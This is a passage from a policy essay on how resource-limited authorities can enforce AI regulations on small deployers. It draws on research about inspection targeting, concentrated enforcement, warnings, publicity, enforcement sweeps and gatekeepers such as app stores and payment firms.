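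Just being on the list cost the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation, according to the working-paper version by Blundell and colleagues. They also found that escalating more steeply than the EPA already did would have made little difference. The comparisons come from simulations of conditions nobody has observed, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

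A study of US water pollution points to a cost that Harrington's model leaves out. Harrington counted the cost of inspections but treated fines as free to impose, although a fine takes staff time, negotiation and sometimes a court case. Suppose an agency promises to fine each of two plants for every breach, and one breaches ten times a year while the other breaches once. Keeping that promise takes ten cases a year against the first plant and one against the second.

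*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) measured this effect among large industrial plants. Frequent violators responded more strongly to extra pressure, but threatening them cost so much more that one additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when the agency aimed it at infrequent violators. If regulators wanted to minimize the number of violations, they were therefore spending too much on frequent violators. An agency might reasonably have another aim, since some violations do far more harm than others.

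The right lesson depends on whether finding or punishing breaches costs the agency more. The water plants reported their own pollution, so the agency spent little on finding breaches and a lot on punishing them. The German staffing plans described earlier show the reverse. Harrington's concern with saving inspections therefore fits better for breaches hidden inside a firm, such as poor oversight of CV software. For a missing chatbot notice, which a program can easily detect, an agency should take care that a few repeat offenders do not take up all its casework time.

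### Inspectors' judgement and statistical prediction

Formal records are one guide to where violations are, but inspectors also know things about firms that no file contains. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to find out how useful that knowledge is. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

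In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues, plants that were randomly assigned more inspections improved their compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

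Computers can make some of these judgements from data. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once ran an inspection programme that concentrated on dangerous workplaces but chose some of them by lottery, so the workplaces it inspected and those it did not were otherwise alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a working paper by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), found that an inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

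They then used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. They ranked workplaces by how many injuries were expected there, and also by how many an inspection would prevent. These rankings may differ because some work is dangerous for reasons an inspector cannot change. Ranking by preventable injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own choices did, and ranking by expected injuries could have averted nearly as many as that. This helps small agencies, because predicting where harm will occur is far easier than predicting how much of it an inspection would prevent. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers urged OSHA to adopt such methods.

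Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks (2018), in *Machine learning for environmental monitoring*, used past data to predict which US facilities would fail a water pollution inspection. They estimated that regulators could have found over seven times as many violations by inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted risk. The estimate fell to about twice as many when every facility kept a minimum chance of inspection and each state stayed within its budget. Both estimates assume that facilities would not have changed their behaviour in response.

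Poor data can lead a regulator to inspect the wrong firms. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania complained that choosing workplaces by reported injury rate alone sent OSHA to many firms that were obeying the law and missed dangerous firms that under-reported injuries or had so far avoided them by luck. The Pennsylvania team planned to add several dozen other characteristics, including signs of financial trouble.

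### Applying this to AI deployers

An AI authority starts with almost none of this information. No official has ever visited the furniture shop, and no one publishes a count of unfairly rejected applicants as OSHA can count injuries. The most instructive precedent is therefore a regulator that also began with little information.

In 2007 the Norwegian environment agency started enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It had barely enforced them before and knew little about the roughly 2,000 importers, whose names it got from customs records. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes how the agency ran its checks as an experiment. It grouped firms by type of goods, size and potential harm, and gave some groups more checks. Within each group it chose firms at random by shuffling the list in a spreadsheet.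 It made 534 checks from 2008 to 2010, of which 114 were visits and the rest were forms that firms filled in themselves.

The agency found violations in 41 percent of the firms that it had not checked the year before, and in 26 percent of those it had. The improvement was larger after visits than after forms. Visits turned up a violation in 54 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for forms. The agency had assigned the two methods at random, so many firms had evidently left something unfavourable off their forms.

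Some firms also received a letter announcing that checks would become much more frequent, but they complied no better than the others. Telle suggested that firms had no reason to act before an inspection, because the agency normally gave violators a warning and time to fix the problem. Cure periods have the same weakness. The problem also applies to Harrington's model, since firms have little reason to fear a first inspection if its only result is closer attention later. Telle's experiment was small and covered one kind of rule, so a firmer letter might do better elsewhere.

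An AI authority could copy this design if it had a list of firms. It might group deployers by use (recruitment, customer service, image generation) and by the number of people affected, and carry out more checks in the groups where a failure would do the most harm. After a year or two, it would know roughly how common violations were in each group.

Harrington's rule alone would leave almost all firms with little chance of inspection. Suppose that all 37,000 German firms in the earlier estimate behave like those in the worked example, and that each of the Bundesnetzagentur's 285 cases counts as one inspection. The watched group would settle at about 475 firms, all complying, and would take up about 237 inspections a year. Ordinary firms would be inspected roughly once in 770 years. The rule would still achieve more than inspecting all firms equally often, which would produce no compliance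 with the same 285 cases.

Shorter checks would increase compliance far more than better targeting would. If a check took one hour instead of 100, the agency could check 77 percent of these firms every year. The expected fine would then be 11.5, more than the cost of obeying the rules, so all of them would comply without a watch list.

Records also lose their value if a firm can escape them. In the example, a watched firm expects to pay about 42.6 more over time than an ordinary one, or about four years' worth of compliance costs. If its owner can close the company and open another for less than that, doing so is cheaper than complying. The person with the image app can set up a new company or web address for almost nothing.

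Firms may start again to escape their records, and an authority can respond in two ways. It can attach the record to things that are harder to replace, such as the director, the bank account or the account with the model supplier. Or it can put every new firm on a watch list until it passes a first check, so that starting again brings no advantage. The second method would also list every honest newcomer, and in a market growing this fast, newcomers may outnumber all other firms. Friesen's lottery avoids this problem because a firm's chance of being drawn does not depend on its age or record.

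Firms may also adapt to how an agency chooses and checks them. Heyes described companies that invest in being hard to inspect, for instance by adding clean but useless parts to a plant so that an inspector's samples are less likely to come from the dirty one. A dishonest AI business could do this more cheaply by showing a compliant version of its service to visitors who look like officials. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage such concealment while more thorough ones discourage it, so he concluded that agencies should inspect less often but more thoroughly.

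A closer inspection can also cover past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which auditors who caught someone cheating then examined either that person's past returns or their next ones. People cheated less when the auditors looked back, because behaving well after being caught could not protect them. Past pollution has usually dispersed by the time anyone checks, but AI systems can record what they did. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. An inspector who finds a fault in the furniture shop's software could use the logs to see how many earlier applicants the fault affected.

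Regulators may best predict violations by small deployers by keeping records on products instead of firms. If one shop's CV software ranks older applicants lower, the same fault probably affects the supplier's other customers, even though no inspector has visited them. Checking ten customers of one product therefore reveals more about each of them than checking ten unrelated firms. This approach fails when the breach depends on what the deployer does. In Voroshilov's simulation, for example, one vague line in the instructions determined how often the agent wrote to the wrong people.

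### Why some checks should stay random

An agency that responded to the Gujarat and OSHA results by sending every inspector where the predicted risk is highest would learn less each year about everyone else. Actors often have clean records only because nobody has inspected them. According to Heyes, a US government audit estimated in 1979 that only 3 percent of the pollution sources officials classed as fully compliant with air limits really were.

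An authority's choice of whom to inspect can also make its suspicions look correct when they aren't. If 20 percent of recruitment agencies and 20 percent of clinics break the rules, an authority that suspects recruiters and inspects 80 of them but only 20 clinics will find about 16 violators among the recruiters and 4 among the clinics. If it compares those counts, recruiters look four times as bad, and it may inspect even more of them the next year. Comparing rates instead avoids this mistake, but the authority still has to inspect some clinics to discover whether they have started to do worse.

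Random checks provide that comparison. They also show whether the risk score works, since inspections chosen by a good score should find violations more often than random ones. Without OSHA's lottery, Johnson and colleagues could not have separated the effect of an inspection from the effect of choosing dangerous workplaces. Random checks also give firms with low scores some reason to comply, as the minimum chance of inspection did in the water study.

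A random check is less likely than a targeted one to find a violation. If the Bundesnetzagentur set aside a fifth of its 285 cases a year for random checks, it could check 57 firms. If 17 of them were in breach, the agency could estimate that about 30 percent of all firms were, give or take 12 percentage points. That is too rough to compare industries. Three years of checks would narrow the margin to about 7 points, although AI products may have changed a good deal by then. It would be better to keep random checks short wherever the rule allows, and use the 100-hour cases for firms that the score or a complaint has picked out.

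### The fairness of risk scores

Inspection is itself a burden. An owner with fifteen employees may lose days finding documents, and a compliant firm gets nothing in return. When regulators target inspections, the same firms bear this burden repeatedly. That seems fair when a firm is targeted for a proven violation, but less fair when it is targeted for resembling other firms that broke the rules.

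A record can also depend on who inspected. In the Dutch training exercise described earlier, one team of food inspectors fined far more often than the other. If fines counted toward a risk score, a snack bar visited by the stricter team would look riskier for years than an identical one visited by the other team. An authority can reduce this bias by recording what inspectors found separately from how they responded.

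Inspectors' mistakes matter most when a firm cannot leave the watched group. In 1984 the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. In theory, the threat of permanent placement there greatly reduces violations. But as Cason and Gangadharan note, if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a compliant firm in breach, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. AI rules make such errors likely, since even officials can disagree about whether a rule covers a system. Entries in a firm's record should therefore expire, and the firm should be able to see and contest them.

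Risk scores can discriminate unintentionally. Financial trouble, an address in a low-rent area or poor command of the local language might predict missing paperwork, but scoring firms on them would direct inspectors towards poorer owners and immigrants. In a well-known case, the Dutch tax authority gave higher risk scores to childcare benefit applicants without Dutch nationality, and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

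An authority that uses machine learning to choose whom to inspect becomes a deployer of AI itself. It should be able to pass the checks it imposes on the furniture shop: a person reviews the ranking before a visit, the authority tests whether owners of different backgrounds receive different scores, and it can give a reason to any firm that asks why it was chosen. If it publishes the full formula, dishonest firms will learn what to hide. It could instead publish the factors it uses and keep their weights secret, so an owner can object to a factor but can't easily calculate how to avoid a visit.

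## Concentrating effort: sweeps, warnings and publicity

A firm's risk of punishment depends partly on how many other firms break the same rule. If an agency can complete five cases a year, a violator is much more likely to be punished when there are ten violators than when there are a thousand. Risk scores and watch lists rank firms individually and leave this out. A small agency can use this by focusing on one group of firms or one practice at a time, warning those firms in advance, and publicizing the punishments.

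### Enforcement overload

Enforcement overload occurs when there are so many violations that the chance of a sanction for any one of them falls too low to deter. Suppose a rule covers 100 deployers, and each gains 10 a year by breaking it. The agency can see every breach but has the staff to impose only five sanctions a year, each costing the violator 60. It picks the five violators at random.

| Deployers breaking the rule | Chance of a sanction for each | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
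|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 100 percent | 60 | Obey |
| 20 | 25 percent | 15 | Obey |
| 30 | 17 percent | 10 | No difference |
| 40 | 12.5 percent | 7.5 | Break the rule |
| 100 | 5 percent | 3 | Break the rule |

If fewer than 30 deployers break the rule, each of them would do better to obey, so the number falls towards zero. If more than 30 break it, those that obey lose money by doing so, and the number climbs towards 100. The same firms, facing the same agency and fine, can therefore end up all obeying or all breaking the rule, depending on how many were breaking it at the start.

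Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, compared enforcement to managing a classroom in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A teacher can deal immediately with a single child who throws a spitball, and the others learn from it. If two children are fighting while six more misbehave, she can't deal with them all, and the class learns that it can get away with almost anything. Kleiman had earlier written in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), a report for the US Justice Department, that offenders, like prey animals, find safety in numbers.

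New AI rules may well be widely violated from the first day, even though hardly anyone has decided to break the law. When the duty to disclose chatbots took effect in August 2026, for example, many small deployers had probably never heard of it.

More staff would solve the problem. With 17 sanctions a year instead of five, the expected penalty would exceed 10 even if all 100 deployers broke the rule, so they would all obey. The agency would then have almost nobody to punish, and could let most of the extra staff go. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed formally in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment an agency hands out. But few AI authorities can triple their staff, even for a year.

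### Taking one group at a time

The agency in the example can get the same result with five sanctions. It announces that it will punish violators in one named group of 25 before it punishes anyone else. If all 25 break the rule, each has a one-in-five chance of a sanction and an expected penalty of 12, so obeying is cheaper. Once they obey, the agency can use the five sanctions to threaten a second group of 25. It keeps the first group under the same threat, which uses no sanctions as long as its members obey. After four rounds all 100 deployers obey, and in principle the agency has punished nobody. If the first group breaks the rule anyway, the agency imposes the same five sanctions as before, but all on that group.

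Kleiman and Kilmer called this "dynamic concentration." In Kleiman's example, Al and Bob each pay $10 to obey a rule and $15 if punished, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. If the enforcer announces that Al comes first, Al obeys. Bob is then the only possible target, so he obeys too. In theory, an agency could rank all 100 deployers this way and get full compliance at once. In practice, few furniture shop owners will follow this reasoning through a list of 100 names, so it is safer to target one group at a time and let each group see that the previous one complied.

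This calculation assumes that the agency can detect breaches. It can miss some, because it is limited by how many sanctions it can impose, not by how many breaches it detects. But if it detects fewer than one breach in six, even a lone violator expects to lose less than 10, and the threat fails however small the group is.

Deployers also have to believe the threat. The agency must be willing to set aside good cases outside the chosen group, which is awkward when a complaint comes with evidence. The fine must outweigh what violators gain, and they must be able to pay it. The AI Act's cap on fines is too low to outweigh the image app's gain.

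Evidence from criminal justice is mixed. Kleiman pointed to HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii in which judges jailed people briefly and immediately after every failed drug test. A later randomised trial at four sites on the US mainland found no general fall in rearrests compared with ordinary probation. The trial tested swift punishment more than taking groups in turn, but it is a reason to doubt that people respond to a credible threat as sharply as the example assumes.

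Agencies can also punish the most serious violations first, as the American law professors Lemos and Stein (2010) proposed. Violators then have a reason to avoid being among the worst, and as their conduct improves, the agency can move on to less serious violations. For image generators, an authority might begin with apps that advertise sexual images of real people, and turn to missing labels once those apps are gone.

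### When inspections are the scarce resource

Kleiman and Kilmer's model concerns an agency that is short of sanctions, but concentrating effort can also help an agency that is short of inspections, for a different reason. Lando and Shavell's *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (a 2002 working paper, published as an article in 2004) uses tax audits as its example. Each taxpayer can gain $100 from a false deduction, and the penalty is $1,000. If the staff can audit 6 percent of taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If the tax office announces that it will audit 12 percent of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120 and they stop cheating. The other half continue to cheat, as they did before.

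Lando and Shavell proved a more general version. Inspectors each do the most good at some particular inspection rate. If an agency has too few inspectors to reach that rate everywhere, it should reach it in as large a part of the population as it can and leave the rest uninspected. For example, if the best rate is 30 percent and the staff could manage only 10 percent across the whole population, they should inspect a third of the population at 30 percent. If the agency has more inspectors than it needs to reach the best rate everywhere, the best policy covers everyone, sometimes at two different rates, but it never needs more than two.

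Concentrating inspections has no advantage when most people gain very little from breaking the rule and large gains are rare. Even a slight risk of inspection then deters many of them, so spreading inspections works better. Concentration also has no advantage if the agency can hire more inspectors at a constant cost, because an inspection rate worth paying for in one place is worth paying for everywhere. The case for concentration applies to agencies that can't add staff for at least a few years, which includes most AI authorities.

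The agency must also tell the group that it is being targeted, since people who do not know where inspections are concentrated will assume an average risk. The group must also be hard to leave. Grouping people by surname meets this condition because few people would change their name to avoid an audit. Grouping AI deployers by industry should work fairly well, because a dental clinic cannot easily move to another industry. Grouping them by software supplier would be weaker, because some could switch to a rival product and keep the same bad practice.

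Once firms obey, an agency short of sanctions can move on, because obedient firms use up none. But if the agency is short of inspections, it has to keep inspecting those firms, because it cannot otherwise tell whether they still obey. The auditors have to keep auditing 12 percent of the taxpayers from A to M every year, so they never reach N.

Rough German figures illustrate how much concentrating enforcement could matter for AI. A program can detect missing chatbot notices, so the main limit is how many sanctions the regulator can impose. The Bundesnetzagentur planned 2,656 hours a year for fine proceedings. If a simple fine takes 50 hours, it could impose about 53 a year. Suppose a clinic saves €200 by leaving out the notice and the fine is €2,000. A one-in-ten chance of being fined would cancel out the saving, so the agency could credibly threaten up to 530 clinics at once. After a scan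 confirmed that they had complied, it could turn to the next 530. If each round took three months, it would get through about 2,000 clinics in a year.

The number of inspections limits how many firms the agency can get to oversee their CV software. The furniture shop obeys only if its chance of inspection is at least two in three, so the agency's 285 full cases would keep about 427 such firms compliant, and it would have to use its cases on the same 427 the next year. That is slightly fewer than the 475 that Harrington's two groups would achieve with the same cases. The hours and the savings are guesses, but the gap between the two kinds of breach would remain even if there were quite large errors in them.

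If an authority starts with a group that is no worse than the others, people in that group, such as clinic owners, may reasonably ask whether this is fair. The authority could draw the order by lot and publish the draw, or start where a breach does the most harm. It should also avoid telling the remaining firms that they are safe. Announcing who comes first is enough to create the threat, and a few random checks elsewhere keep the other firms from treating the announcement as permission to break the rules.

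### Why warnings can prevent a slide

An agency that has reached high compliance can lose it by accident. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, studied this after noticing that the Norwegian pollution authority almost always gave violators a second chance. In their model, the authority checks every firm in every period but has a fixed budget for prosecutions. When more violators share that budget, each case is weaker and each penalty is lower. Above a certain number of violators, the penalty is less than the cost of complying, and all the firms stop complying.

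In their example, 1,000 firms each pay $20,000 to comply, and the authority has a prosecution budget of $100,000. The tipping point is 10 violators. Every firm intends to comply, but in an average period eight of them (0.8 percent) break the rules by accident, for example because an employee forgets a procedure. The number of accidental violators exceeds 10 in 18 percent of periods, so the authority has about a 95 percent chance of losing control within 15 periods. Regaining control costs much more than keeping it. With no accidents, any budget above $10,000 could sustain full compliance, while ending mass violation would take more than $10 million.

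A warning gives firms time to correct a mistake before the authority prosecutes. In the model, the authority then has to prosecute only firms that fail twice, about one every 16 periods, and the chance of losing control in any period drops from 18 percent to practically zero. Firms in the model do not exploit the second chance, because waiting for the warning means paying for proof that they have since complied, on top of the cost of complying.

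Advice and warnings, the lower steps of the enforcement pyramid, are therefore useful even when every firm is purely selfish, because they keep honest mistakes from using up the capacity to punish. But Nyborg and Telle assumed that the authority checks everyone all the time, and conceded that warnings may help less when detection is the main difficulty. If inspections are rare, firms gain by waiting for a warning before they comply, as they do under a cure period. Warnings therefore suit rules on chatbot notices much better than rules on the oversight of CV software.

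Agencies send many warnings, but Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* reports that the legal scholar Delcianna Winders found almost no published data on what they achieve. In her case study of the US Animal Welfare Act, also described there, warnings often failed to bring about compliance. Letters from Norway's environment agency telling importers to expect more frequent checks also made no difference.

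Other letters have worked. In an Austrian field experiment published in 2013, researchers sent differently worded letters to households suspected of not paying the television licence fee. Receiving a letter raised compliance substantially, and stressing a high risk of detection raised it further, while appeals to morality added nothing. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* cites a study in which a written reminder of the penalties changed how insurance customers made their claims. The British regulator's letters about cookie banners also got most recipients to change their sites.

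One plausible explanation is that a letter works when the recipient thinks somebody has already looked at their case and will look again. A clinic owner who receives a screenshot showing that the notice is missing from her chatbot, along with the date of the next check, has much better reason to act than one who receives a circular about the AI Act.

### What one fine does to other firms

The best evidence that sanctioning one firm affects others comes from US paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large mills that had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

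In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all the mills in the same state. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others. Mills apparently learned that their regulator was willing to impose fines. The size of the fine mattered much less, since a fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about 1 percent more. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine.

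Shimshack and Ward's follow-up paper, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that even mills well within their limits cut their discharges further after regulators fined other mills.

These results favour many modest fines over a few huge ones, which suits small deployers who could not pay a huge one. But the conditions were unusually good for deterrence. Each state had only a handful of mills, whose professional managers had good reason to follow what happened to the others. Every mill also reported its own pollution monthly, so violators knew the regulator would probably find out. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, although Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections and other formal action.

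The contrast between fines and notices also seems to conflict with the case for warnings. The two findings are compatible if warnings work because firms have seen the agency impose fines. In that case, a new AI authority's warning letters would have little force if it sent only letters for its first two years.

### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others). It did not tell employers about the cutoff. An employer penalised $39,000 was therefore much like one penalised $41,000, except that the second was more likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces.

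After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The improvement lasted at least three years, and serious accidents fell as well. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have to carry out 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft had put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The 73 percent is also an indirect estimate. Offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points, so Johnson scaled up the difference between the groups on either side of it. Even if the true effect is a third as large, a press release would still be one of the best uses of an afternoon's work by an enforcement agency.

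Workplaces in other sectors did not respond, however close they were, and neither did those in areas with weak trade unions. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared workers could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) says the decline of local newspapers may make publicity less effective.

Publicity about AI deployers may work less well for the same reason. Rejected applicants have no union and mostly never learn who else the software rejected. Few patients would change dentists over a missing chatbot notice. A recruitment agency probably has the most to lose, because its clients could be liable for discrimination and can easily go elsewhere. An authority with time for only a few announcements should therefore choose cases that customers or business partners will care about, with at least one in each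 sector it wants to reach, because a story about a recruiter probably won't influence clinics.

Publicity is also a punishment, and no law caps it. A report in the local paper may hurt a shop with fifteen employees more than the fine does, and a successful appeal will not undo the damage. The authority can reduce the risk of injustice by waiting until its decision is final before publicising it. For a first, minor breach, it can describe the case without naming the firm, although nobody knows whether unnamed cases deter as effectively as named ones. It should also limit how many cases it announces. Nyborg and Telle pointed out that a single prosecution may get a lot of press attention, but if there are hundreds of similar ones, each gets hardly any.

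### Operation AI Comply

A sweep is a short, announced burst of checks or cases aimed at one practice or group. The best-known sweep concerning AI is Operation AI Comply, which the FTC launched on 25 September 2024 with five cases against businesses that used AI hype or sold AI technology that others could use to deceive (FTC, 2024). EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the companies, and Werner (2024), in *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*, followed up on the outcomes in August 2025.

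| Company | What the FTC alleged | What became of the case |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It advertised a chatbot as a match for a human lawyer without testing it | Agreed to pay $193,000 |
| Ascend Ecom | It sold online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable; customers lost at least $25 million | Operators banned from selling business opportunities, assets handed over for refunds |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It had no evidence for its promises of income | The same |
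| FBA Machine | It promised guaranteed income from AI-powered shops; customers lost up to $15.9 million | Shut down in July 2025, operators barred from similar schemes |
| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce false customer reviews | Order in 2024, withdrawn in December 2025 |

PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes* reports the settlement with DoNotPay. The sweep did rather well. Four of the five cases ended in a payment, a ban or a closure, and three of those removed people from a trade in which they had allegedly taken tens of millions of dollars. But according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff themselves remarked that these three were old-fashioned schemes for selling dubious business opportunities. Mintz's *FTC Launches Operation AI Comply* (2024) also notes that the FTC had sued FBA Machine in June, three months before the launch.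 The sweep was partly a way of presenting cases that the agency would have brought anyway.

The FTC's approach is inexpensive and sensible, but it differs from concentration as Kleiman described it because the agency did not tell a defined group beforehand that it would pursue them first. A seller of fake AI income schemes could see from three similar cases that the FTC was interested in that trade. A small firm that exaggerated what its chatbot could do had only the DoNotPay case to go by, and could not tell how many more such cases the FTC would bring. Nobody has measured whether misleading AI claims became rarer afterwards.

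Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI writing tool with a feature that drafted testimonials and reviews. A 2024 FTC order banned it from offering any service that generates them. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. It was the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which it was to review past orders. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the five-seat commission's two remaining members, both Republicans, made the decision.

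The commission reasoned that the law does not allow it to condemn a service merely because somebody could misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). That reasoning does not protect companies that lie about their own AI products, and the FTC went on suing them under its new leadership. In the same week it warned companies about possible breaches of its rule against fake reviews, as Mondaq reported. But the threat of enforcement became much weaker for providers whose general-purpose tools help customers to deceive.

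A withdrawn order may be worse for deterrence than no order. Other providers learned from the Rytr case what the agency would not tolerate, then learned fifteen months later that its position could change with the commissioners. A small agency with five cases to announce should therefore choose cases that rest on settled law and test novel legal theories separately in court.

### Sweeps in Britain and China

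Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried something closer to the theory, though not specifically for AI. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a firm has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, without going to court. It spent the first months reviewing the websites of more than 400 businesses for hidden fees and pressure selling. In November 2025 it opened its first eight cases, against firms including the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo, and announced the same day that it was sending advisory letters to 100 others.

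Each of the 100 firms had reason to think the CMA had looked at its website, and the eight existing cases showed what might follow. Suppose all 100 ignored their letters and the CMA could manage eight more cases. Each firm would have an 8 percent chance of a fine, and at the maximum of 10 percent of turnover, its expected penalty would be 0.8 percent of turnover. Many firms probably earn more than that from hidden fees, so in theory the letters could fail if every firm held out. But each firm would have to trust the others to do the same, and its lawyers are unlikely to advise that.

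An AI authority could copy the CMA's design at a smaller scale by scanning chatbots in one profession, opening two or three cases, and sending letters to everyone else with the same fault. It would have to change how it delivers the warnings, because most of the CMA's recipients probably had staff to handle letters from regulators, and small AI actors may not.

China has run much larger sweeps. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first stage dealt with products, such as tools that "undress" people or clone their voices without consent, and with missing labels on AI-generated content. The second dealt with uses of AI such as spreading rumours and impersonating others. By June the regulator reported that it had acted against 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products, including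 apps and small programs that run inside larger apps. It also reported removing 960,000 pieces of content.

No Western authority comes near these numbers. The regulator reached them by ordering the big platforms to do most of the searching and deleting, so the method relies more on intermediaries than on fear of punishment. The totals are the regulator's own, and they count only removals, so they don't show how much remained or came back. The regulator runs such campaigns every year, often against related abuses, which may mean that the effects fade once a campaign ends or that new abuses keep appearing. When a three-month campaign has a published end date, violators can close until it is over.

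### How long the effect lasts and who hears of it

Among the paper mills, the effect of a fine fell from 64 percent in the first year to 27 percent in the second. Police crackdowns also tend to reduce offending for a while after the officers leave, before it recovers. Dilmé and Garrett (2015), in *Residual Deterrence*, offer an explanation that does not assume offenders forget. In their model, it is costly for a regulator to move its staff from one task to another, so after a conviction firms expect the inspectors to stay for some time, and behave. The longer there is no new conviction, the more likely it is that the inspectors have moved on, and offending resumes.

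On this account, the effect lasts longer if firms can see that the agency has invested in a lasting presence, for instance by setting up a permanent team for recruitment software. A campaign team with borrowed staff may lead firms to expect that the agency will soon move on. An agency can also return without notice to a group it dealt with a year earlier, which takes little effort when software does the checking. OSHA's press releases may have worked for three years partly because OSHA kept issuing them.

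*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) also uses a model to show that enforcement does more good before an illegal market has grown, when the same resources are spread over fewer violators. A tobacco company paid for the study, but the reasoning is the same as in the example of the 100 deployers. AI use among firms has risen by a third or more in a year in some countries, so an authority that waits two years to begin may start well past the tipping point.

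Publicized enforcement can't deter people who never hear about it, and small deployers are the least likely to hear. Paper mills employ people to follow their regulator, but the owner of a dental clinic doesn't read FTC press releases and may not think of herself as using AI at all. Research on policing suggests that an agency should make sure its warnings reach people like her. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* explains that a threat can deter only the people it reaches. In focused deterrence, a strategy against gun violence, police and others therefore tell particular groups directly and explicitly what will happen if they continue.

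An AI authority can reach a clinic through the dental association's newsletter, the company that built the clinic's website, or a letter addressed to the clinic. Johnson's results suggest that news of enforcement is most useful when it concerns a nearby business in the same trade. News that the authority fined a dentist in the next town €2,000 over a chatbot will probably get more clinics to comply than news of a €2 million fine for a technology company. None of these routes reaches the person with the image app, whose name the authority does not know.

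## Acting through app stores, payment firms and AI model suppliers

An authority that cannot identify who runs an image app can still see which companies the app depends on. The app needs somewhere to run, a way to take card payments, adverts to bring in customers, and an AI model. A firm that supplies one of these and can withhold it is a gatekeeper. There are far fewer gatekeepers than deployers, and most stand to lose more from a dispute with a regulator than they earn from any one customer.

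This approach can save a lot of staff time even when nobody is hiding. Suppose 2,000 dental clinics run chatbots without a notice, and five website companies installed them all. At the 5 hours assumed earlier for a letter, a reply and a follow-up check, contacting every clinic takes 10,000 hours. Full cases against the five website companies, at 100 hours each, take 500 hours, and a company that changes its standard template also fixes its future chatbots. But if 400 small companies had installed the chatbots, full cases against all of them would take 40,000 hours, so the saving depends on how concentrated the suppliers are.

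### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither committed an offence nor gained most from it, but could have prevented it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied his four conditions to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the offender.
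2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the offender wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

The image app meets the first condition because the maximum fine leaves its owner with 93 percent of the revenue. It meets the second if an app store earns commission on every sale. It meets the fourth because an app that advertises "undressing" is easy to recognise. The third is doubtful because the owner may move to another store or payment firm.

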